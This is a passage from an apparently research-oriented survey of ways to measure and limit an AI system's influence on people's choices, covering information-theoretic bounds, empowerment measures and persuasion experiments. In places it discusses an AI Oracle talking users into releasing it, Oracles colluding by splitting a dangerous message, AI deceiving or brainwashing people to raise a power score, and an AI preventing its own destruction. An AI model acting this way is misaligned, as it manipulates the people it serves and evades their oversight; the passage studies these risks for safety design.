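Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used transfer entropy in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* to identify which of a robot's movements affected the people near it. Six people took part in eight sessions, producing about 15 minutes of data. They chatted about neutral topics with a human operator, who appeared by video on a tablet mounted on a wheeled robot. The operator drove the robot forward or backward or turned it on the spot, and a camera on the robot tracked its distance from the participant.

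The researchers trained a neural network to predict this distance a tenth of a second ahead, using the previous two seconds of distances and robot movements. They then hid the movements, except those of the last half-second, and made the prediction again. The transfer entropy was the increase in uncertainty. (The last half-second had to stay in because the camera moved with the robot, so the robot's own motion changed the measured distance.)

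Transfer entropy peaked after an approach ended, when participants tended to step back, and after a retreat began, when they promptly moved closer. Turning on the spot seemed to make little difference to how far away participants stood.

The study shows that the method can pick out plausible moments of influence, but not much more. The method counts an action as influential if knowing about it makes the future less uncertain, but an action can help predict a choice without causing it. The operator chose when to move the robot, so something in a participant's manner might have prompted both the robot's approach and the participant's next step. Stepping back from a robot is also very different from choosing a job. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small and recommend trying models better suited to causal reasoning. They also suggest that a robot could use such measurements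 to guide its own behaviour. It could use them to influence people either less or more.

Transfer entropy is harder to estimate when people change during the measurement, as they would over months of using an assistant. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a standard significance test, which compares an estimate with estimates from shuffled data, fails when the measured processes are changing.

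The measured influence also depends on where in the chain of events researchers measure it. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, simulated a four-limbed walking robot whose limbs report to one another how much force they have produced. When one limb failed and central guidance dropped out, these reports improved the prediction of a limb's next action by about 2.3 bits, though the estimate varied by about as much between runs. The reports did not consistently improve predictions of how far the robot would later stray from its route. Similarly, an AI might largely determine what a student decides to study, yet researchers who measured its influence on the student's salary ten years later would detect almost none.

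### Why a short answer limits influence

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the message, and that entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible messages. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit of influence, and an n-bit answer carries at most n bits. This bound does not depend on how clever the AI is or how gullible the person is.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that fits this bound. An Oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions, and the danger is that it might talk its users into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must choose from a list of allowed answers, such as the companies on a stock exchange. They argue that a message must have some minimum length to be dangerous, so a list of shorter messages should be safe even if the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent. This argument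 doesn't use mutual information.

Both arguments apply to one exchange at a time, but twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from more than a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider designers who trust only messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The designers could ask two Oracles for half the answer each. But if nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single Oracle could do the same over several questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require it to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

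The bound is far too loose to be useful for ordinary conversation. A reply of 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,000, could carry almost 1,000 bits, while a choice between two jobs contains at most one bit. Designers would have to shorten replies drastically before the limit had any effect, and they would have to count every way the AI can signal. For example, a yes-or-no Oracle that may decline to answer has three possible messages, so its limit is about 1.6 bits, and more if it can vary its response time.

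A designer could instead penalise an AI for the mutual information between itself and its surroundings. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested a version of this in reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which invited readers to list principles for an AI that could carry out a limited task without destroying the world. To discourage the AI from acquiring resources, Kulveit proposed measuring its mutual information with distant parts of the environment. If the AI began to mine an asteroid, for example, the state of the asteroid would come to depend on the AI's plans, and the penalty would rise.

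The proposal is a single line in a list that Kulveit wrote in about 40 minutes, and it concerns resources, not human choices. Extending it to the choices of the AI's own user is awkward, because an assistant that has read someone's letters already shares information with that person's choices before it says anything. The penalty would therefore discourage the assistant from learning about its user. The idea works better for choices outside the AI's task. A travel assistant has to influence which train its user takes, but how the user votes need not depend on anything the assistant says.

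### Where bits mislead

Suppose an AI recommends job A to everybody, which raises the probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.95. This is a large shift in the baseline, but the mutual information between message and choice is zero, because a message that never varies doesn't help an observer predict who will choose what. Directed information has the same defect in a stronger form. Abel and colleagues show that it is zero for any environment that always reacts the same way to the same history. A developer could therefore reduce a chatbot's score to zero by removing the randomness from its replies, without making them any less persuasive.

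One repair is to decide by coin toss whether each person hears from the AI. In the example, the toss and the choice would share about 0.21 bits of information. But someone then has to decide what happens to the people who don't hear from the AI, which again means choosing a baseline.

Another possibility is to measure how far people's choices still depend on what they want. Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, uses this to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. After honest persuasion, people who like red shoes buy red ones and people who like blue shoes buy blue ones. If everyone buys red shoes whatever their goals, they have been manipulated. When half the customers like each colour, goals and purchases share 1 bit of information in the honest case and none in the manipulated one. The measure can therefore detect manipulation even when the AI tells everyone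 the same thing.

However, this measure would not change if the AI sold everyone the wrong colour, because the shoes would still reveal perfectly what each customer had wanted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this: the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens stays the same if somebody rewires the world so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome.

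Bits also don't measure what is at stake in a choice. One bit can settle whether someone drinks tea or coffee, or whether they agree to a dangerous operation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes this point about empowerment with the example of a button that cuts the power to a million houses, where the choice to press it or not is only one bit. Conversely, if someone in the room writes down everything the AI does, the AI has the maximum possible influence in bits, though it may have no effect that matters. A limit in bits therefore needs separate weights for different kinds of choice, which information theory doesn't provide.

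Rare but large effects add little to the average. Suppose people who talk to an AI normally have a 1% chance of lending their savings to a stranger, but one message in a thousand makes them certain to do it. The mutual information is about 0.007 bits, less than a quarter of the figure for the job offers. If the AI talks to a million people, a thousand of them receive that message, and about 990 lend money they would otherwise have kept. The rare message has a divergence of about 6.5 bits from the average, so a limit on each message would rule it out, while a limit on the average would not.

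The most serious problem is that mutual information can be positive without any influence. Suppose half of a group of job seekers lean towards A and will choose it with probability 0.7, while the other half are undecided. The AI knows this from their browsing histories, so it sends the commute message to those who lean towards A and the even-handed message to the rest. Neither message changes anyone's mind, but the records would look the same as in the first example, with 0.03 bits of mutual information. Directed information and transfer entropy correct the error only if the person's recorded past reveals the leaning, and it may not if the researchers never saw the browsing histories.

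Dubnov likewise warns that a shared command can make two processes predictable from each other, and checks for this by shuffling the recorded messages and testing whether the predictions get worse. This can show that the right message at the right time helps to predict an action, but not what would have happened if the sender had sent something else, because every recorded action is a response to the original message.

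Influence in bits has to be defined by intervention. The experimenter picks the AI's message at random and measures the mutual information between that message and the person's choice. Picking at random breaks any link between the message and what the person was already inclined to do. A developer can avoid giving anyone bad advice by randomising among replies it considers acceptable, but the result then covers only the differences between those replies and leaves out any influence they have in common.

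Free text makes influence harder to measure because almost every chatbot reply is unique. A naive calculation pairs each reply with exactly one choice, so the replies appear to determine the choices completely. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, avoid this by measuring usable information, which is how much a text improves the predictions of a particular kind of model. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original in Shannon's sense, but a model that can't decrypt it can use much less.

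Frey and Ethayarajh measured influence in the opposite direction, from product descriptions on the online marketplace Etsy to the choices of an AI. One model selected listings, and another learned to predict those decisions with and without the text. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT contained almost no usable information about the decisions. Later listings contained 0.143 bits, out of a possible 1. Frey and Ethayarajh attribute the rise to sellers adapting their listings to AI shoppers, whether deliberately or by imitating successful competitors.

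Their definition also lets a seller change a listing to suit machines only if the information that people can use falls by no more than a set tolerance, measured in bits. This limit protects people's ability to decide but doesn't restrict what they choose. Frey and Ethayarajh had no records of what human customers did, so they could test the limit only indirectly.

### Capacity and use

A designer can limit either the influence an AI could have, measured by the channel's capacity, or the influence it does have, measured by directed information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove, for a person acting on the world, that directed information never exceeds capacity, because capacity is a maximum over all possible ways of behaving and the actual way is one of them. The same reasoning applies to an AI acting on a person, so a limit on capacity also limits the AI's actual influence.

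The guarantee requires restrictions that usually block useful messages as well. In the job example, the AI has a capacity of 0.30 bits only because it could spread the bankruptcy rumour, and it cannot reduce that figure by being honest. Someone has to make the rumour impossible to send, for instance with a list of allowed answers, a limit on length or a filter.

If an AI is penalised for having capacity, it may reduce that capacity in bad ways. Amodei, Olah and colleagues mention an agent that destroys a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. An adviser under a similar penalty might hurry someone into an irreversible decision today, because it would then have no power over that decision tomorrow.

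A limit on use lets the AI say anything that doesn't influence people too much. An AI can meet this limit by restraint, but someone has to verify that it has, and reading its replies is not enough. According to *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, influence also depends on how susceptible the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where the system is deployed. Automated tests can show that a model has begun trying to influence people, but not how much people's behaviour changes. Verification therefore requires experiments with human participants, and the results may not hold for other users or longer conversations.

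A limit on capacity is easy to check when the AI chooses from a short list of answers, since one can just count them. It is much harder to check in open conversation, where nobody knows the most persuasive thing an AI could say. Experiments cover only the messages someone thought to test, so they give only a lower bound on capacity.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, aims to remove the incentive to influence people without reducing the capacity to do so. The Oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine hides its answer from everyone and later checks it against events. It gets no reward when anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its answers can still affect people. In the paper's simulation, the Oracle correctly forecasts that a company will make a profit of 6 if no one reads the forecast. When investors do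 read it, the company makes 7.8. The Oracle has no incentive to aim for this effect, but a measure of how much of the channel's capacity is used would still count it.

### The precedent in computer security

Computer scientists also moved from a ban to a limit when they tried to control how information flows through programs. The ban, called noninterference, requires that nothing done in one part of a system can influence what another part later sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated it in 1982 at the research institute SRI. Fredrikson explains in *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference* that the property can protect confidentiality, by keeping secrets from influencing public outputs, or integrity, by keeping untrusted inputs from influencing trusted data. Integrity is closer to the case of an AI and a person's choices.

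Strict noninterference would make a password checker impossible. The checker has to accept the right password and reject wrong ones, so its response depends on the secret. For a random four-digit PIN, one guess reveals on average about 0.0015 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. A leak that small is harmless once, but a thief with unlimited guesses will eventually learn the whole PIN, so cash machines allow only a few attempts.

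Researchers therefore began to measure leaks in bits, generally using mutual information, and to tolerate small ones. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, objected that mutual information can give a badly wrong estimate of the danger if an attacker has only one guess. Smith compared two programs that handle a random secret. One publishes the entire secret if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise publishes only the number 1. The other always publishes the secret's last few bits. The figures below are for a 32-bit secret, with the second program publishing the last five bits.

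| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything one time in eight | 4.2 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Always publishes the last five bits | 5 bits | 1 in 134 million |

The program that leaks slightly less by mutual information is millions of times more dangerous. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is an average suited to many uses of a channel, while an attacker may see only one output. Smith proposed measuring the leak by how much it improves the attacker's best single guess. Even this measure depends on what the attacker already knows. Malacaria points out in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) that the ranking can reverse if the secret is not uniformly random. For example, if everyone knows that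 the secret isn't a multiple of eight, the first program reveals nothing new.

These researchers were protecting secrets, so the parallel with AI influence is purely mathematical, but Smith's measure still applies. Suppose an observer sees a person's choice and tries to guess which of two messages the AI sent. The measure's highest value is log₂(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between the choice distributions after the two messages. For the job offers, d is 0.2, which gives about 0.26 bits. For the message that makes people lend their savings, d is 0.99, which gives about 0.99 bits, however rarely the AI sends it. Mutual information ranks the two cases in the opposite order. If one of the two "messages" is the baseline, d is the size of the shift, so a limit on worst-case leakage is a limit on the shift in different units.

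## Measuring what a person can still do: empowerment and open options

The size of a shift measures how far an AI has moved a choice, but not what the person could still do after a change of mind. Suppose a former nurse does not intend to return to nursing, and the AI that handles her paperwork lets her professional registration lapse. None of her choices changes, so the shift is zero, but she has lost an option she might later want. Now suppose an AI teaches a man to drive, and the probability that he takes the bus to work falls from 0.95 to 0.2. The shift is 0.75, yet he can still do everything he could do before. A limit on shifts would allow the first AI's action and stop the second's, while a rule protecting people's power to act would do the reverse.

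### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this power in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the future states of its world:

empowerment = max I(actions ; future state),

where I is mutual information, as before, but now the person is the sender and the world is the receiver.

When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures a person can bring about. A tenant who can move to any of four towns has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an AI letting agent allows the homes in two of those towns to go to other people, the tenant has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

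Empowerment can also fall while every future remains possible. Suppose a housing office sends the tenant to the requested town 70% of the time and to one of the other three, chosen at random, the rest of the time. The tenant's request leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the destination, so empowerment is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. That is less than the 1 bit the tenant would have with two towns and a reliable office. If the office ignores requests, empowerment is zero.

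Futures add to a person's empowerment only if they are distinguishable and within the person's reach. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that can open four doors for someone. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four therefore gives the person no more empowerment than opening the fourth door and one of the two that lead to the same place.

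### Assistants that try to empower people

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help, and it may guess wrong. Du and colleagues proposed rewarding the assistant for the person's empowerment instead, so that it can help without knowing the person's goal.

They tested this on a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach. An assistant that considered two candidate goals, one of them correct, got the person there in all 100 trials, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the success rate fell to 55%. The failures occurred when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. The empowering assistant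 succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps, because it worked without candidate goals.

Empowerment is hard to compute outside such small worlds, because it requires searching over everything a person might do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later. A neural network can estimate this from observed behaviour. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated player that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the player's rewards and 5 for the method from *AvE*.

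Effective empowerment has a drawback for anyone who wants to protect options, because it measures the control a person exercises rather than the control they could exercise, which Klyubin's version measures. Someone who is certain to accept job A has no effective empowerment over the choice of job, however many other offers they hold, because their action never varies.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real goals are not spread this way. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but hardly anyone cares where each speck of dust lies.

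Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to language models that help people write code. These assistants often start well but keep writing past the point where the programmer had a decision to make. The training method, Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It selects the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, then trains the assistant to write exactly that much and stop.

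Predictability matters for empowerment because a predictable word has little entropy, so it can carry little information about the later text. A programmer therefore gives up almost no control by letting the assistant write it. Letting the assistant write a less predictable word doesn't always give up more control, since the wording of a comment may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

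In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one small model as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. A language model also wrote the programs used for training, so these results involved no human behaviour.

The researchers then had 18 people try both Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long.

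This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at a suitable point. It is weaker evidence about empowerment, because the comparison assistant was not trained in when to stop, and simply training it to write less might have pleased people as much. The experiment did not measure how much control participants had over the finished program. The threshold was also loose, since the version participants used could learn from any continuation with an estimated probability above about 6%, although a long passage can have a probability that low even when each word is quite predictable.

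### Keeping goals within reach

Research on side effects offers another way to protect people's options. It starts from option value, the value of keeping goals reachable in case the person turns out to want them. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be in the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of additional goals. Neither was designed to measure what a particular person can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) that a state can remain reachable only because someone else brings it about. If an AI decides where the tenant lives, all four towns may still be reachable, but the tenant's own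 actions no longer matter.

Turner later defined a condition called non-obstruction, which does concern the person. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal in some set, switching it on leaves the person at least as able to achieve that goal as leaving it off:

V(goal, AI on) ≥ V(goal, AI off) for every goal in the set.

V is how well the person would do if they had that goal and pursued it as well as they could. Suppose someone might turn out to want any of three lives. The table gives invented numbers for their chance of achieving each.

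| Possible goal | AI off | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a teacher | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Become a nurse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Settle abroad | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The second AI raises the average chance more than the first, but only the first is non-obstructive. The condition guards against an AI that is very good at helping with the goal its designers intended but gets in the way of the rest. The set need not include every goal, so an AI that thwarted only would-be torturers would still be non-obstructive for all the goals its designers wanted to protect.

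Non-obstruction depends on a do-nothing baseline, so the problems with that baseline apply to it too. If another AI would have killed everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone counts as obstructing nobody. People might also replace an AI that stayed off, which is also a problem for Harms's formula. Turner responds by imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited time, such as a month.

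Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn the person's chances of achieving different goals into a single number. For each possible goal, they take the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced a little for delay. They raise each probability to a power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm:

power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining each goal)^ζ.

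Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment. The suggested exponent of 2 gives extra weight to reliability. Two certain goals are worth log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. The AI can use this measure without identifying the person's goal, because the sum covers all of the goals.

Unlike channel capacity, this measure uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person is always about 20 times as likely to pick their preferred option as any other single option on the menu. As the menu grows, there are more possible mistakes, so the total chance of making one rises.

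| Options on the menu | Channel capacity | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

An AI that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the best menu here has about 19 options, and a menu of 100 leaves the person worse off than a menu of five. Because their model accounts for human mistakes, the AI also has a reason to ask for confirmation. In one worked case, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI does best by asking them to confirm each order once before it acts.

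The evidence for these behaviours comes from proofs about small, stylised situations. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also included a grid-world experiment. Both versions call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

### Queen Alice and her servants

Each of these measures requires a choice between defining power as getting what one wants and defining it as being able to change the outcome through one's own actions. Max Harms, whose manipulation formula includes a term for lost power, explored this choice with the example of Queen Alice's dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the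 other dishes 15% of the time.

She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. Her dinner has an expected value of

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

Harms compares this with what Alice would get if the order came from someone with randomly chosen tastes. Each dish would then be equally likely, so the average value to her would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3. The difference, about 31, is her power over dinner. If the servants always obeyed, her expected value would rise to 70 and her power to about 56.7.

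Now suppose the servants learn to read Alice's wishes from her body language. They always bring her favourite dish and ignore her orders. She eats pizza every night, which is worth 80 to her, but her power is zero. Harms calculates this by keeping the order that the real Alice would give and imagining that the servants see somebody else's wishes in her body language. Since they ignore the order, the dinner is as random as in the comparison case, and the difference is zero.

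Klyubin's empowerment is zero here too, because nothing Alice orders affects what she eats. The servants would score perfectly on a measure of whether she gets what she wants, and many people would be happy with them for a choice like dinner. The case for counting Alice as powerless is that she can't correct the servants if they misread her or if she wants something her face doesn't show.

Harms noticed that, worryingly, the measure rises when mistakes have worse consequences. Suppose the servants obey every order, but someone replaces the cake and broccoli with dishes that Alice values at −100. The expected value of her dinner falls from 70 to 62, but a random dinner is now worth −40, so her power rises from about 57 to 102. An AI maximising this measure could therefore raise it by making every alternative to Alice's choice horrible.

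### From attaining goals to controlling the world

Klyubin's empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure can both be high or both be low, but one can also be high while the other is low. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the two are related through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens.

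The proof assumes that a person has one of several equally likely goals and that no outcome satisfies more than one of them. An observer who sees the outcome can guess that the person wanted the goal it satisfies. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then gives the minimum information the outcome must carry about the goal for the guess to be right that often. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, the minimum is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1 bit.

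The next step uses the fact that a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The outcome cannot reveal more about the goal than the directed information that flows from the person's actions to later events. That flow, in turn, cannot exceed the capacity of the channel, which is the person's empowerment. Put together,

minimum implied by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

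Someone who can attain many goals must have a good deal of empowerment, but someone with a good deal of empowerment may be unable to attain any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an AI that maximises empowerment makes every goal unattainable. A person has three moves and one of four goals, and the AI can enable either the routes to the goals or a board of seven switches unrelated to them, but not both. With the board enabled, the person can flip any one switch or none at each move, which gives eight possibilities, or 3 bits, per move. Over three moves, that makes 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot attain any goal. With the routes enabled, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximises empowerment would therefore enable the board. Adding switches or moves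 widens the gap without limit.

Empowerment counts all the different outcomes a person can bring about, including trivial ones such as where the dust in a room settles. A phone with a thousand wallpaper settings would therefore score well even if it could not make calls.

Goal revelation fails in a different way. It can be just as high when every goal leads to the wrong outcome, because the outcome still reveals what people wanted. In an example with two goals, people attain their goals 90% of the time and the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about which goal they had. If each goal is instead made to lead to the wrong outcome, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, but people never attain their goals.

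These cases are contrived, so the researchers also generated 50,000 random situations that excluded both faults. In groups of 50, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 58% of the time. An AI choosing among them would often choose differently depending on which measure it used.

The proof also yields a test for systems already in use. It requires records of how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals a typical outcome satisfies, wanted or not. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and each outcome satisfies one goal on average. An outcome picked without regard to the person's goal would then satisfy it 10% of the time. The outcomes must reveal at least

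0.8 log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.97 bits

of the 3.3 bits there are to learn about people's goals. If the figure declined over several years, that could be a sign that people were losing control. But someone has to record what each person was trying to do, and the figure is also positive when people attain their goals less often than chance would allow, so the success rate needs checking separately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because training a system to raise the figure would make the figure unreliable.

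### How well power measures protect choices

A person's power can rise even as an AI changes their values. Suppose a woman would choose painting as a career with probability 0.8, until an AI persuades her that only finance is respectable and the probability falls to 0.1. But her new salary increases the number of ways of life within her reach from four to six, so her power rises from 2 bits to 2.6. Heitzig and Potham's measure covers all the goals she might have, so it doesn't depend on which one she actually has. Non-obstruction has the same gap, because it compares how well she could pursue each goal with and without the AI's influence. She could pursue painting at least as well as before if she still wanted to, but the AI has changed what she wants. Harms concedes that an AI whose only aim was to empower people would have no reason to avoid brainwashing them.

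Harms considered weighting each goal in his measure by how likely the person is to have it, but found that an AI could then raise people's power by making their values more random. He therefore fixed the weights in advance, which removes that incentive but also disconnects the measure from what people want.

An AI can also raise people's power by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about one another. For example, villagers might all stop maintaining a shared well if they learned how little their neighbours contribute. An AI could keep the water flowing by exaggerating everyone's efforts, and the villagers would then have more power, by this measure, than if they knew the truth.

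More options are not always better, even for someone who never makes mistakes. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Much of what people value, such as marriage or a vocation, consists partly of giving up alternatives. Someone who asks an AI to refuse their later requests for junk food wants fewer options.

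Some of a person's power may depend entirely on the AI. If a man can no longer manage his money but has an assistant that does whatever he asks with it, his measured power is high but would collapse if the assistant failed. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against people's power, which would give it a reason to keep them capable without it. They also find that an AI maximising their measure would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Protecting people's power this way would deny them one of their most important options.

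### Power taken from bystanders

An assistant can also empower its user at someone else's expense. Yang and colleagues studied this on a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a target square, and a new target appeared elsewhere whenever one of them reached it. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment beside each assistant with its empowerment beside one that moved at random. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts and gives the share in which the bystander lost empowerment.

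| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no instructions to harm anyone. In one layout, the assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them back, pushed them towards the bystander's target and then stayed on the target. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. Assistants that served an inferred goal and could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. The researchers suspect these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Those trained on empowerment already assumed the bystander would move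 at random, so they had less to gain from freezing.

The percentages count any loss of power, however small, and they depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. The bystanders were simple programs that did not learn to keep out of the way. Even so, the results show that an AI that empowers its user can reduce other people's power. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, but the choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable.

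To remedy this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer targets.

A plain sum still lets a large gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham add up people's power in a way that gives the most weight to those who have least. With one setting of their formula, no gain for three other people, however large, can make up for taking away somebody's last bit of choice. How strong that protection should be is an ethical question, which they leave to designers as a parameter.

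### Adding a limit on value change

Measures of power don't capture changes in values, and measures of shift don't capture lost options, so a designer could use both. Harms combined them by multiplying the gain in a person's power by the similarity between their values with the AI and without it. He chose a product because he did not know how much power a given change in values is worth. But multiplying still fixes a trade-off between the two, and a large enough gain in power can offset any change in values. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two values, and an AI makes them certain of one. The KL divergence is ln 2, so the similarity is exp(−ln 2) = 0.5. If this AI also gives the person 20 units of power, it scores 10, the same as an AI that gives them 10 units and leaves their values unchanged.

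Two separate limits avoid this. One would forbid the AI from reducing a person's power below the baseline, and the other would cap the shift in their values. Heitzig and Potham mention the first kind of limit as a possible use of their measure, but warn that the AI may sometimes have no action that satisfies it.

Together, the two limits would stop the AI from changing the painter's values beyond the cap to move her into finance, however much her salary rose, and from letting the nurse's registration lapse just because she had no plans to use it. If the designer measured power as Harms does, the limits would also stop the AI from taking away Alice's ability to give orders and serving her unspoken wishes instead.

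The second limit would still count good teaching as a shift, and it needs a baseline for what the person would otherwise have come to value. It also can't discount switches that nobody cares about, which takes a measure of attainable goals. It protects bystanders only if the designer applies both limits to them too. The villagers with the well keep their values and gain power, so an AI could deceive them without breaking either limit. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham suggest a further penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts.

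The couple who want a child are the hardest case for a limit on lost power. If an AI helps them adopt, they end up with fewer options than they would have without it, even though they always wanted the child. The limit therefore needs an exception for options that people choose to give up. But an AI that could persuade people to give up options could use this exception to remove any number of them. The exception is safe only if somebody measures how far the AI shifted the decision.

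## How far AI systems have been found to shift choices

Most of the examples so far used invented shifts, but researchers have measured real ones in large randomised experiments, usually by comparing people who talked to an AI for a few minutes with people who did something else. Most of the effects were between 4 and 20 points out of 100, though in one shopping experiment the effect was nearly 40. The figures depend heavily on what the comparison group did and on whether the researchers recorded opinions or actions.

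### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these projects, a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and 15.9 points further with the most effective combinations of model, prompt and training.

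A point on a rating scale is not a percentage point of probability. An average rise of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other. The average does set a minimum for the total variation distance between two groups' answers, because that distance is always at least the difference between their averages as a fraction of the scale. A shift of 9.4 points therefore implies a distance of at least 0.094 between the two groups' ratings, but it doesn't show how much anyone's vote would change.

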